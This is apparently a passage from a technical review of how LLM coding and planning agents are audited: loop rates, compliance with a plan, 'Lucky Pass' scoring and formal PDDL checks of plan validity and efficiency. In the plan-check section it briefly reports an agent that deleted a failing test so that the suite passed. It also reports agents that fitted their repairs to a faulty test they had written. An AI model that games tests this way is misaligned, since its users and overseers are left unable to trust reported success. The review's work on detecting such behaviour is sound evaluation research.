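| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 1.0 | 37.7 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The DeepSeek and Gemini models hardly looped. *TIDE* concludes that larger models in the same family consistently loop less, but the table shows that the larger Qwen3 model looped more than the smaller one in FrozenLake.

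To relate loops to speed, *TIDE* uses the "area under variation", which is the share of tasks solved so far, averaged over all steps up to a limit. With a limit of 30 steps, a task solved at step 5 scores 0.85 and one solved at step 25 scores 0.18. In FrozenLake, tasks with more looping had lower scores for all four models shown. Some of this relationship is automatic, because repeated actions use up steps and an agent that hasn't solved its task has more time to loop.

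*TIDE* calls a low loop ratio necessary but not sufficient for good performance. A low ratio is certainly not sufficient, since DeepSeek-V3.2 had a loop ratio of 0.0% in WebShop and still failed 59% of the tasks.

Large models did loop when they had to operate a screen. Qwen3-VL-235B had a loop ratio of 32.6% on Android phone tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 1.4% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, but 21.6% on a similar set for Windows. Many looping actions in OSWorld were clicks, which suggests the agents were missing their targets. These ratios are less certain than those for text tasks because the analysis treats two nearly identical screenshots as the same state.

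### Confidence and repetition

*TIDE* also reports that action entropy is much lower during loops than at other steps, and attributes most loops to overconfidence. Action entropy here measures the model's uncertainty about a single choice, so it is closer to $D(s)$ than to the spread of actions over a whole run. The comparison doesn't show whether the model's confidence causes the repetition or results from a context already full of the same action.

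Probability theory supports the first explanation for an agent that doesn't learn from feedback. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the expected number of matching pairs among $k$ independent choices:

$$\binom{k}{2} \sum_u p(u \mid s)^2$$

In four visits to that state, the agent that reads 80% of the time after a failed test would average about 4.1 matching pairs out of a possible six. An agent that chose each of the two actions half the time would average 3.

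*Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) provides better evidence by directly changing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's choices are. Lower temperatures led to more retries in 21 of 24 comparisons. But fewer retries didn't always help. In one household-task setting, a method with fewer retries also had a lower success rate.

### Loops in newer models

Loop ratios were near zero in the five text environments, but they are higher on some other tasks. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in environments whose rules the agents had to discover, such as a set of lights in which one switch works only when certain others are on or off. Models with higher loop ratios again had lower success rates. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the strongest model overall, but in 13 of the 47 failed runs that Xu and colleagues examined, it kept repeating invalid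 actions despite being told that they had failed. It explored too little in 38 of the 47.

Chen and colleagues tested still newer models on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. Their loop rate is the share of *runs* with at least one looping action, so it can't be compared with *TIDE*'s share of *actions*. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a loop rate of 34.0% when its full history was available.

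Long runs often contain more text than a model can take in, so many harnesses replace older steps with a summary. This makes loops more common. Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose from 29.0% to 57.3% when the harness began summarizing, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rose to 47.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least with its full history but had the largest relative increase, to 2.9 times its original rate. The Gemini increases may be somewhat inflated, because they compare all full-history runs with only the runs long enough to trigger a summary.

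With summaries in use, runs that contained a loop failed more often:

| Model | Failure rate with a loop | Failure rate without a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

As with run length, hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures.

Chen and colleagues also tested directly whether missing records cause repetition. They restored 300 situations from Qwen3-8B's runs and sampled the next action eight times, with and without the record of the last completed call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time when the record was present and 48.8% of the time when it was missing. An agent that repeats a search because the harness deleted the result may be acting rationally, in which case the audit should attribute the repetition to the harness. But missing records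 don't explain all the repetition, since a quarter of the summarized runs repeated a call that still appeared word for word in the context.

Chen and colleagues trained models to avoid looping, using each looping action as a bad example and the agent's next different, non-looping action as a good one. For Qwen3-8B, the loop rate fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than five, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so the loops had mostly wasted time. At points where it had previously looped, the trained model often just submitted an answer. Success rates rose by about seven percentage points for the larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which could put some of the saved steps to use.

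## How is a run compared with an expected order of work?

An auditor needs a reference plan to judge whether an agent did its work in a sensible order, because counts of repeated actions don't show that. The plan can be the order of work in the agent's instructions or a set of earlier runs that solved the same task. An instructed order is usually the same for every task, so it may suit some tasks badly. Earlier runs fit the task better, but they contain only solutions that agents have already found, and the best one may not be among them.

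### A run as a graph and a string

The harnesses SWE-agent and OpenHands instruct the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, repair it and test the repair, in that order. Liu and colleagues built Graphectory, which can check whether a run follows such an order.

Graphectory turns a log into a graph whose nodes are distinct actions. Actions with the same type and arguments share a node, so an agent that opens the same file twice returns to the same node. Some arrows show the order in which the agent acted. Others show location, leading from a folder to a file inside it or from a file to a block of code. Each node also records whether the action succeeded and whether it belongs to the locating (L), patching (P) or validating (V) phase described earlier.

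A run can be written as a short string that lists its phases in order. A subscript shows the number of consecutive steps in the same phase, and the string leaves out actions outside the three phases, such as submitting. The username run from the first section becomes $L_2PVLPV$.

Liu and colleagues examine two SWE-agent runs that repaired the same Django fault, django-10973. One used Devstral-Small, a small model specialised in coding, and the other used DeepSeek-V3.

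| | Devstral-Small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 15 | 9 |
| Distinct actions | 13 | 9 |
| Phase string | $L_5P_5LPV$ | $L_6P$ |
| Tests its repair | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Passes | Passes |

The Devstral agent found the faulty file, `client.py`, in four steps and wrote a test to reproduce the fault, which also counts as part of locating it. It then edited the file line by line until the same edit failed twice. It looked at the file again, made a last edit, ran its test and submitted. The DeepSeek agent took six steps to find the file, repaired it in a single edit, thought about edge cases and submitted without running anything.

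Subtracting distinct actions from steps gives the number of repeats. Devstral has two (the failed edit and the second look at the file) and DeepSeek has none. But $L_6P$ does not show that the DeepSeek agent opened the wrong folder, went back up to the parent folder and then entered the right one. The graph shows this backtracking as a time arrow from a folder to its parent, against the direction of the location arrow.

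### Shortcuts, backtracks and plan violations

Liu and colleagues ignore the subscripts when they compare a run with the expected order L, P, V, so Devstral's string becomes LPLPV. They define three kinds of departure from that order.

| Departure | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | A transition that skips a phase | L → V |
| Backtrack | A transition to an earlier phase | P → L, V → P, V → L |
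| Plan violation | A run that leaves out a phase or starts the phases out of order | LPL, PLV |

LPLPV contains a backtrack but complies with the plan, because an agent may revisit a phase. $L_6P$ contains no shortcut or backtrack, but it violates the plan because the agent never validates.

A backtrack may be a sign of trouble or an ordinary part of the work. Graphectory distinguishes the two by the last action before the backtrack. If that action failed, Graphectory counts the backtrack as evidence of poor reasoning or tool use. Devstral's return to `client.py` falls in this group because it followed a failed edit. The backtrack in the username run probably would too, since the agent went back to reading after a check exposed the second faulty validator. The first repair was incomplete, as the rule implies, but a good planner would also have gone back after learning that.

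The plan check catches one kind of cheating. The earlier agent that deleted the failing test, ran the suite and submitted never edited ordinary code, so all its work counts as locating and its string contains only L. Its run violates the plan, although it is coherent. However, an agent that changes an irrelevant line and then runs an irrelevant test would comply fully.

### What 4,000 runs looked like

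Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent and OpenHands with four models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a total of 4,000 runs. Runs that failed to resolve the issue generally had larger graphs with more repeated actions. They often ended while the agent was still locating or patching the bug, whereas successful runs almost always ended in validation.

They also searched for the longest phase patterns shared by at least 30% of runs in each group. These are the most common ones for SWE-agent on tasks of medium difficulty, where a superscript means that the bracketed part repeats:

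| Model | Resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small | $L\,(PV)^2$ | $L_2\,(PV)^3$ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $LPV$ | $L\,(PV)^2$ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $LPV$ | $L\,(PV)^2$ |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $L_6PVLV$ | $L_7PVLV$ |

For the first three models, failed runs go through more rounds of patching and testing than successful ones. The comparison is between tasks of similar difficulty, so hard tasks alone are less likely to explain this, although "medium" tasks range from 15 minutes to an hour of estimated human work, according to Liu and colleagues' source. For Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four, successful and failed runs follow nearly identical patterns, and the size of its graphs didn't reliably distinguish them either. The order of phases therefore seems least informative for Claude Sonnet 4, which already follows the expected order.

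Successful runs were inefficient. Liu and colleagues sampled 600 runs, half of them resolved. They flagged suspicious stretches automatically and read those by hand. They found nine patterns of wasted work and searched for them in all 4,000 runs. Four concern locating, such as scrolling through overlapping parts of a file, and five concern patching, such as undoing an edit that had worked. In the worst example, an agent tried 183 times to replace text in one file, without success, until it reached the cost limit.

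All nine patterns also occur in resolved runs, though less often. Claude Sonnet 4 had more wasted locating work than the weaker models, despite its higher success rate. When people read what the automatic rules had flagged during validation, they found that none of it was waste, which is a good reason not to penalise repeated testing by default. Some of the patching waste also comes from the editing tool, which replaces one exact string with another. An edit fails if the string differs by a space or occurs twice in the file.

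### Does correcting the flagged patterns help?

If these patterns only accompany failure, removing them should change nothing. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a monitor to SWE-agent that updates the graph after every step. It reacts to three things:

- **Plan violations**, such as submitting without validation. The monitor removes the latest step and tells the agent which phase it skipped.
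- **Repeating cycles of actions.** The monitor again removes the latest step, and it asks the agent to summarise the failure and choose one decisive next step.
- **Long stretches in one phase**, such as five steps of locating without an edit. The monitor keeps the step but adds a hint.

They tried this only on 86 cases, selected from 153 runs that had shown such problems. They repeated each task three times without the monitor and kept the cases in which the problem came back at least twice. Claude Sonnet 4 was not among the models.

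| Model | Cases | Resolved without monitor | Resolved with monitor | Steps without | Steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| Devstral-Small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 | 39.6 |

The gains of 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points come from small numbers. The percentages correspond to 9 resolved cases without the monitor and 19 with it. (The Devstral figures with the monitor only work out for 45 cases, so one run seems to be missing.)

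More seriously, the two columns use different rules for success. Without the monitor, a case counted as resolved only if the agent resolved it in *every* repetition where the problem appeared, which means two or three successes in a row. With the monitor, success appears to be judged on one run. Suppose the monitor had no effect and an agent had a 30% chance of solving each case on every attempt. The success rate would be 9% under the two-run rule, 2.7% under the three-run rule and 30% with a single run. The actual bias is smaller because real chances differ between cases, but it could still account for much of the improvement.

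The fall in cycling from 100% of cases to under 10% for each model also overstates the improvement, because the 100% results from how the researchers chose the cases, and the monitor deletes looping steps from the record. Plan violations fell less completely, from 37–74% of cases to 9–18%. Liu and colleagues suspect that an agent skips testing its repair, even when told to test it, if it considers the repair finished.

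The experiment is still the right kind of test, because it changes the behaviour instead of correlating it with success. A more convincing version would count success the same way in both groups and send a neutral message to a third group at the same moments, to check whether any benefit comes merely from interrupting a stuck agent.

### What happens when the plan changes

In a follow-up study, *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions. They analysed 21,120 SWE-agent runs by four models under eight versions of the plan. Their standard plan has four phases because it separates reproducing the fault from navigating the code.

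They score compliance as the cube root of the product of three fractions. One is the share of the plan's phases that occur in the run. Another is the largest number of phases that first appear in the right relative order, divided by the number in the plan. The last falls below 1 when the run contains phases outside the plan. Two of their examples show how this works:

- An agent reproduces the fault before navigating, then patches and validates. All four phases occur and three are in the right order, so its score is $(1 \times 0.75 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.91$.
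- An agent navigates, patches and submits. Only two of the four phases occur, which lowers both of the first two fractions, so its score is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$.

The standard plan does not include running the project's existing tests. An agent that follows all four phases and also runs those tests scores $(1 \times 1 \times 0.8)^{1/3}$, or 0.93, which is lower than the score of an agent that follows the phases but skips the tests. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues recognise that running these tests is good practice and treat the lower score as a sign that the plan is incomplete.

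Resolved runs followed the standard plan significantly more closely than unresolved runs for Devstral-Small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 mini's resolved runs followed it less closely, though this difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction step on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so the runs that complied most were the most likely to fail. Ranking its runs by compliance would therefore largely rank the tasks by difficulty.

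Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell sharply, although it had followed the plan least closely, so a plan may help even an agent that doesn't visibly follow it. Repeating the plan every five steps raised all four rates.

But some repairs succeeded only without the plan. After repeated runs to exclude chance, each model had 4 to 16 such tasks out of roughly 290 to 400. In these tasks, the agent with the plan wrote a faulty test to reproduce the problem, then kept adjusting its repair to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and got the repair right. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some of these repairs. They conclude that compliance with the plan is a useful signal but shouldn't become a target.

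Outside benchmarks, programmers often keep standing instructions for agents in a file alongside the code. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 such instructions with the changes that agents submitted and found average compliance of 59.8%. Agents tended to follow an instruction either always or never, so few instructions had a compliance rate near the average. This method uses only finished changes, so it can't check the order of work.

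### A reference made from successful runs

AgentLens, from Sahoo and colleagues, builds its reference by merging five other runs that solved the same task into a branching graph. Runs share a path while they take equivalent steps and split where they differ. Each path from start to finish is a known way to solve the task. For the username fault, two successful runs might share the search and the first read, then split because one repairs the ASCII validator first and the other starts with the Unicode one.

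Agents rarely take exactly the same steps, so the merging has to tolerate small differences. For example, two reads or edits count as equivalent if they concern the same function or their line ranges overlap by at least 30%. AgentLens never includes the run it is scoring in the reference for that run.

AgentLens then computes four signals, using its phases of exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration.

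| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | Whether the run visits the reference's steps in a similar order | 0.20 |
| Set coverage | The share of the reference's steps that the run matches in any order | 0.15 |
| Coherence | How often the run moves forward through the phases without going back or retrying blindly | 0.30 |
| Temporal profile | Whether the mix of phases in each third of the run resembles the reference | 0.35 |

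Coherence needs no reference at all. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

$$\Phi_{\text{coh}} = \frac{f}{f + b}\left(1 - \frac{r}{T}\right)$$

where $f$ is the number of forward moves (including moves into orchestration), $b$ the number of backtracks, $r$ the number of blind retries and $T$ the number of transitions. Staying in the same phase counts only towards $T$.

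In the appendix's example of a chaotic run, six of the twelve transitions go forward, two backtrack and four stay within a phase. Four of the twelve are blind retries, which come from a cluster of identical edits. Since six of the eight moves between phases go forward, the score is $6/8 \times (1 - 4/12) = 0.50$, though the appendix reports 0.51. A run that explores, implements and verifies without turning back scores 1.

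The formula treats every backtrack alike. If the agent in the username run opens files with `cat`, and submitting counts as orchestration, its phases contain five forward moves and one backtrack, so it scores 0.83. It loses points for that backtrack even though it was responding to what its test revealed. $L_6P$, the run that never tested its repair, explores for six steps, makes one edit and stops. It has no backtracks, so it scores 1. The other signals therefore have to detect missing verification, and this score measures only part of what "coherence" means for a plan.

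The published scores don't always match this formula. One run in the appendix has five exploration steps followed by one implementation step, with a listed coherence of 0.40. The formula gives 1 unless three of the five transitions were blind retries. The released code is worth checking before reusing the measure.

### Lucky Passes

Sahoo and colleagues applied AgentLens to 1,815 OpenHands runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 1,136 runs that passed, they rated 229 (20.2%) as Ideal, 785 (69.1%) as Solid and 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", which passed despite a poor process.

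| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality of passing runs | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
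| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

Every model changes rank, and GPT-4o rises from last to third. The quality score here covers only the one-third of GPT-4o's runs that passed, so the rise doesn't make it a good programmer. Its rank stayed the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, so easier tasks probably don't explain the rise. When Sahoo and colleagues averaged over failed runs too, GPT-4o fell only to fourth.

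They sort the Lucky Passes into five groups by fixed rules:

| Group | Runs | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | About 36 steps, of which about 20 are wasted |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Matches about 17% of the reference |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | At most eight steps and no test |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | Takes a different but orderly route |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | About 50 steps with little focus |

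Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal runs, and GPT-4.1 produced all five with excessive exploration. In one of those five, GPT-4.1 repaired a single line early on and the tests passed at step 43, but it explored for another 57 steps and used 2.6 million tokens in total. The success rate doesn't measure this extra exploration, which matters to an operator who pays for tokens.

Some of the other labels are not fully supported by the measurements. "Incomplete implementation" suggests that the repair has gaps the tests missed, but the rules assign this label based on a run's low overlap with the reference, without any examination of the repair. A short, unverified run may also come from a model that has memorized the published repair.

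Some of the 122 Lucky Passes may be errors in the data. One task, requests-1724, supplies 16 of them. In a case study of five passing runs on that task, scores ranged from 22 to 88. According to the appendix, one of the low-scoring runs wrote only a script to reproduce the bug and never changed the source code, and another made no edit at all. Unchanged code can't start passing tests that it used to fail, so either the edits are missing from the logs or the tests didn't depend on them.

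### How far to trust the Lucky label

Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights of the four signals to separate passing from failing runs in a pilot set of 278 runs on other tasks. With these weights, the score had an AUROC of 0.766 on the main set, so it is related to success. But a low score can't show that a successful run was lucky, because the weights were chosen so that a low score mostly means a run looks like the ones that fail.

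The exact weights matter little. Changing any weight by 0.05 lowered the pilot AUROC by at most 0.006, while removing a whole signal lowered it by 0.016 to 0.037. Simply comparing each run with its closest successful run predicts success better, with an AUROC of 0.805. Sahoo and colleagues prefer the merged reference because it also shows where a run left the known paths.

The Lucky, Solid and Ideal ratings use a different formula. It drops the temporal profile, adds two measures of how fully and in what order a run covers the reference's phases, and gives every passing run 10 points for passing. A passing run is rated Lucky below 47 points, Ideal at 70 or above, and Solid in between. The lower cutoff is rounded up from the threshold on the other score that best separated passing from failing runs in the pilot set. Sahoo and colleagues call the upper cutoff a reporting convention. The 10.7%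 figure therefore depends partly on their choice of cutoff, and the differences between models are probably more robust than the percentage.

Original solutions are the hardest case for any method based on earlier runs. AgentLens handles them partly by giving weight to orderly work as well as to overlap with those runs. About 53% of passing runs followed an unusual but orderly route, and these were usually rated Solid. The "divergent but valid" group contains original solutions that were still rated Lucky. Excluding them lowers the Lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4% and doesn't change the order of the models by Lucky share. The number of original solutions marked down may be larger, because they can also land in the "incomplete" group.

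Sahoo and colleagues ran further checks with newly built references, which gave a Lucky share of 8.3% as the baseline:

- Removing Lucky Passes from the references raised the share to 9.2%. Without this step, 30 of the 47 tasks had at least one Lucky Pass that could enter the reference.
- Excluding all runs by the model under test lowered seven of the eight models' quality scores, by up to 3.8 points. Agents therefore get a little credit for resembling themselves, but the ranking changed only among the top three.
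- Changing how similar two steps must be to count as equivalent left the share and the ranking as they were.

None of these checks shows whether a person who read the Lucky Passes would call them poor work. The human annotators in the study labelled single steps, not whole runs. Until someone compares the Lucky labels with human judgments of whole runs, the labels are best used to choose which successful runs to read.

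### Scoring a run without a reference

*AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for web-browsing agents, scores whole runs without needing a reference run. A language model reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and gives marks from 1 to 4 on five criteria. On 30 runs, these marks had an average correlation of 0.57 with human marks, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

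| Criterion | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Breaking the task into steps | 0.78 |
| Reading what comes back | 0.62 |
| Checking its own work | 0.56 |
| Clarity of the task's goal | 0.54 |
| Backtracking and exploring | 0.39 |

Agreement is lowest on backtracking, where the agent gets a high mark for recognising a wrong turn and going back, and no mark if it never needed to. This rule is much closer to Bratman's idea of reconsidering for good reason than a formula that subtracts points for every backtrack, but it is harder to apply consistently. With only 30 runs, the 95% interval for this correlation is about 0.03 to 0.66, so the agreement might be fair or almost absent.

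Ou and colleagues also used the marks to select training data. They scored 46,000 training examples from web tasks, then trained one copy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on all of them and another on the best 6,000. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the model trained on the best examples succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 7.8% for the model trained on all of them.

Matching the full set with 13% of the data is useful in itself, but a gain of about one percentage point is only eight of WebArena's 812 tasks and could easily be chance. The smaller set was also not compared with 6,000 randomly chosen examples, which might have done as well. And because one criterion rates the task's goal, any real benefit could come from clearer tasks instead of better planning. Sahoo and colleagues propose a comparison with random selection for AgentLens. They would train the same model on equal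 numbers of high-scoring and randomly chosen successful runs, then test both versions on new tasks.

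## How far do an agent's actions fall short of the best available plan?

Some tasks can be described formally, with every rule and the goal specified. A program can then check whether each action was allowed and whether it brought the agent closer to the goal. It can also compute the shortest solution, so the auditor doesn't depend on a reference plan built from runs that happened to succeed. Puzzles and small simulated workplaces can be described this way, but a large software project can't. If the goal weren't stated, the auditor would first have to infer it from the agent's behaviour.

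### Efficiency and regret

The usual language for these descriptions is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A PDDL description lists each action's effects and the preconditions that must hold beforehand. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the final state satisfies the goal.

Suppose blocks A and B stand on a table, C sits on A, and the goal is to have A on B. A robot arm holds one block at a time. It can *pick up* a block only from the table and *lift off* a block only from another block, and in both cases nothing may be sitting on the block it takes. The shortest solution has four actions: lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up A, and put A on B. An agent does this instead:

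| Attempt | Action | Allowed? | Distance to goal afterwards | Actions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Put C on B | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | Pick up C | No, C is not on the table | 4 | – |
| 4 | Lift C off B | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Put C on the table | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | Pick up A | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Put A on B | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The distance to the goal is the number of actions in the shortest solution from the current state, and it starts at 4. Attempt 2 is the wasted move, adding two actions because it raises the distance from 3 to 4 when a better move would have lowered it to 2. Attempt 4 undoes the mistake and adds no extra actions, because by then it is the best move available.

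The efficiency ratio is $L^*/|\pi|$, where $L^*$ is the length of the shortest solution and $|\pi|$ is the number of actions the agent took. If the shortest solution has four actions, and the agent takes six plus a forbidden one that the environment refuses, the ratio is 4/6, or 0.67. Counting the refused attempt lowers it to 4/7, or 0.57. If a forbidden action ends the run, the agent has failed and scores zero.

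Regret is the difference between the best possible result and the result the agent got:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \max_{\tau'} R(\tau') - R(\tau)$$

Here $R$ is the total reward of a run. If every action reduces the reward by one point and the run reaches the goal, regret is the number of extra actions, which is $6 - 4 = 2$ in the example. The losses at individual steps add up to the regret. If $d_t$ is the distance to the goal after step $t$, the loss at that step is $1 + d_t - d_{t-1}$ actions. Over a run of $T$ steps that reaches the goal, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving $T - d_0 = T - L^*$.

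Two wasted actions give a ratio of 0.67 on a four-action task but 0.97 on a 63-action task, while regret is 2 in both cases. Neither measure accounts for what the agent knew. Someone who knew about the username fault could repair it in three steps (two edits and a submission). By that standard, the eight-step run in the first section has a ratio of 3/8, although its searches and tests were sensible.

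### What ended the runs

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) on 50 tasks in five domains, including block stacking, parcel delivery and hospital bed management. The models saw the tasks in ordinary English, while a hidden PDDL description determined whether each action was legal. The researchers deliberately chose models without special training for long reasoning, so the results may not hold for newer models that have it.

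In the offline version of the test, the model wrote a complete plan. In the online version, an agent acted step by step and could query the current state at any time, but a forbidden action ended the run. Working online should be no harder. The agent can fetch the whole description with four queries, write the same plan that it would have written offline, and carry it out within the step limit. Even so, every model did worse online. These are the success rates on the 40 tasks that had a solution:

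| Model | Offline, plain prompt | ReAct | Reflexion | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

The last three columns show online agents. A ReAct agent writes reasoning before each call. Reflexion adds a memory of lessons from earlier mistakes, and Critic has the same model review each proposed action in a separate call. The best offline result, 77.5%, came from GPT-4o when prompted to think step by step.

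The agents averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 queries of the current state per run. Only 7.3% of actions followed a query made since the previous action. Forbidden actions ended about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks and caused 84% of the failures.

Everything in these tasks is visible and predictable, so an agent that tracks the state correctly doesn't need to query it, and rare queries aren't a fault in themselves. They also can't explain why agents did worse online than offline, since the offline models couldn't query at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that online agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

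Neither Reflexion nor a critic improved on ReAct for any model, but both had little chance to help. Reflexion could learn only from badly formed calls, because a forbidden action ended the run. The critic was given the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state. Its rejections also counted toward the step limit, so 15.0% of its runs on solvable tasks timed out, compared with 0.6% for ReAct. With only 40 tasks, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 22.5 percentage points.

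The offline plans that succeeded were nearly always efficient. Their average efficiency ratio was 0.95, and 83% of them were as short as possible. These models mostly failed by breaking rules rather than by taking long routes, so measuring only the efficiency of successful plans would have missed the main problem.

The other ten tasks had no solution, and the agent could succeed only by reporting this. Models did so in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). Bratman's condition that a planner must reconsider an impossible action rarely applied, because the models seldom recognised the impossibility.

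### Breaking a rule at the first action

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) compares language models' plans with those of conventional planning programs. Its current results cover plans that eight models wrote between June and September 2026: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two sizes each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3. In 58.3% of the invalid plans, the first action broke a rule. On average, 3.55 actions per plan were executable, while the shortest solutions averaged 9.47 actions. In one example, Gemma 4 26B began by picking up a block that was on another block, the same mistake as attempt 3 above.

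These averages hide enormous differences between prompts. Here is how often Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a valid plan:

| Prompt | Block stacking (harder set) | Parcel delivery |
|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 0% | 0% |
| English, one example | 0% | 0% |
| English, with tracking of the state | 90% | 0% |
| PDDL, one example | 90% | 50% |

With the first two prompts, the eight models together solved essentially none of the harder block-stacking problems, and almost none of their actions were executable. A model that can solve 90% of these problems can presumably make a legal first move, so the failures suggest a problem with how those prompts describe the task or how the parser reads the answers. The raw responses are worth reading before these failures are treated as bad planning.

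The 58.3% figure therefore applies to one mixture of models, tasks and prompts, not to any particular model. It also excludes about a third of the expected 16,000 plans, because the parser could not read a plan from those attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved nearly all the problems with only three blocks.

Formal checking can still reveal differences that a success rate doesn't show. When scheduling satellite observations, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 6 Sol both wrote valid plans 39% of the time, but 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans obeyed every rule, compared with 74% of Claude's. Almost all of GPT 6 Sol's failed plans obeyed the rules but missed the goal, whereas many of Claude's contained a forbidden action.

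Armony and colleagues also report that 60.46% of plans made no progress from the starting state. This figure is too pessimistic, because they measure progress by how long a plan follows the states of one reference solution. Satellite tasks can often be done in several orders, so a valid plan can start differently from the reference and get no credit. With the PDDL prompt, 81% of Claude Opus 4.8's satellite plans were valid, yet the average plan got credit for only 0.05 correct steps. Measuring the distance to the goal, as in the block example, would avoid this problem, although it requires a new search from every state.

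### Choosing each step well is not always planning

An agent can obey every rule and still plan badly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language-model agents plan badly because they choose one step at a time. In their model, the agent gives each available action $a$ in state $s$ a score $\hat u(s,a)$ for how good it looks now, then takes the action with the highest score.

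Suppose an agent scores going left at 0.6 and going right at 0.5, but left leads to a dead end and right leads to a prize worth 100 points. The agent goes left and gets nothing, so its regret is 100. Because the scores don't depend on what happens later, the prize could be any size, and so could the regret. Beam search, which keeps several partial paths instead of one, has the same weakness if it uses these scores to decide which paths to drop. An agent that looks ahead to the prize before choosing would go right.

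This argument depends on the score ignoring the future. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best total result the agent can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ at every step plans perfectly, even though it chooses one step at a time. The proof therefore shows that choosing by scores that ignore the future can be disastrous, but whether language models choose this way has to be tested.

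Wang and colleagues mainly tested agents that answer questions by following links through a database of facts. The default model was LLaMA 3.1 8B, and some comparisons also used LLaMA 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers set traps, links that score well at first but lead away from the answer. Agents that chose one step at a time took a trap at their first decision 55.6% of the time, and beam search took one 71.9% of the time. With a short lookahead, the rate was 23.6%. It was 17.8% with FLARE, the paper's own method, which simulates several possible futures but commits only to the next action.

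Part of this result follows from the definition of a trap, which is an action that the local score favours. The researchers found stronger evidence that the first choice matters by forcing the first action. The methods performed about equally well after a correct action, and all of them failed after a trap.

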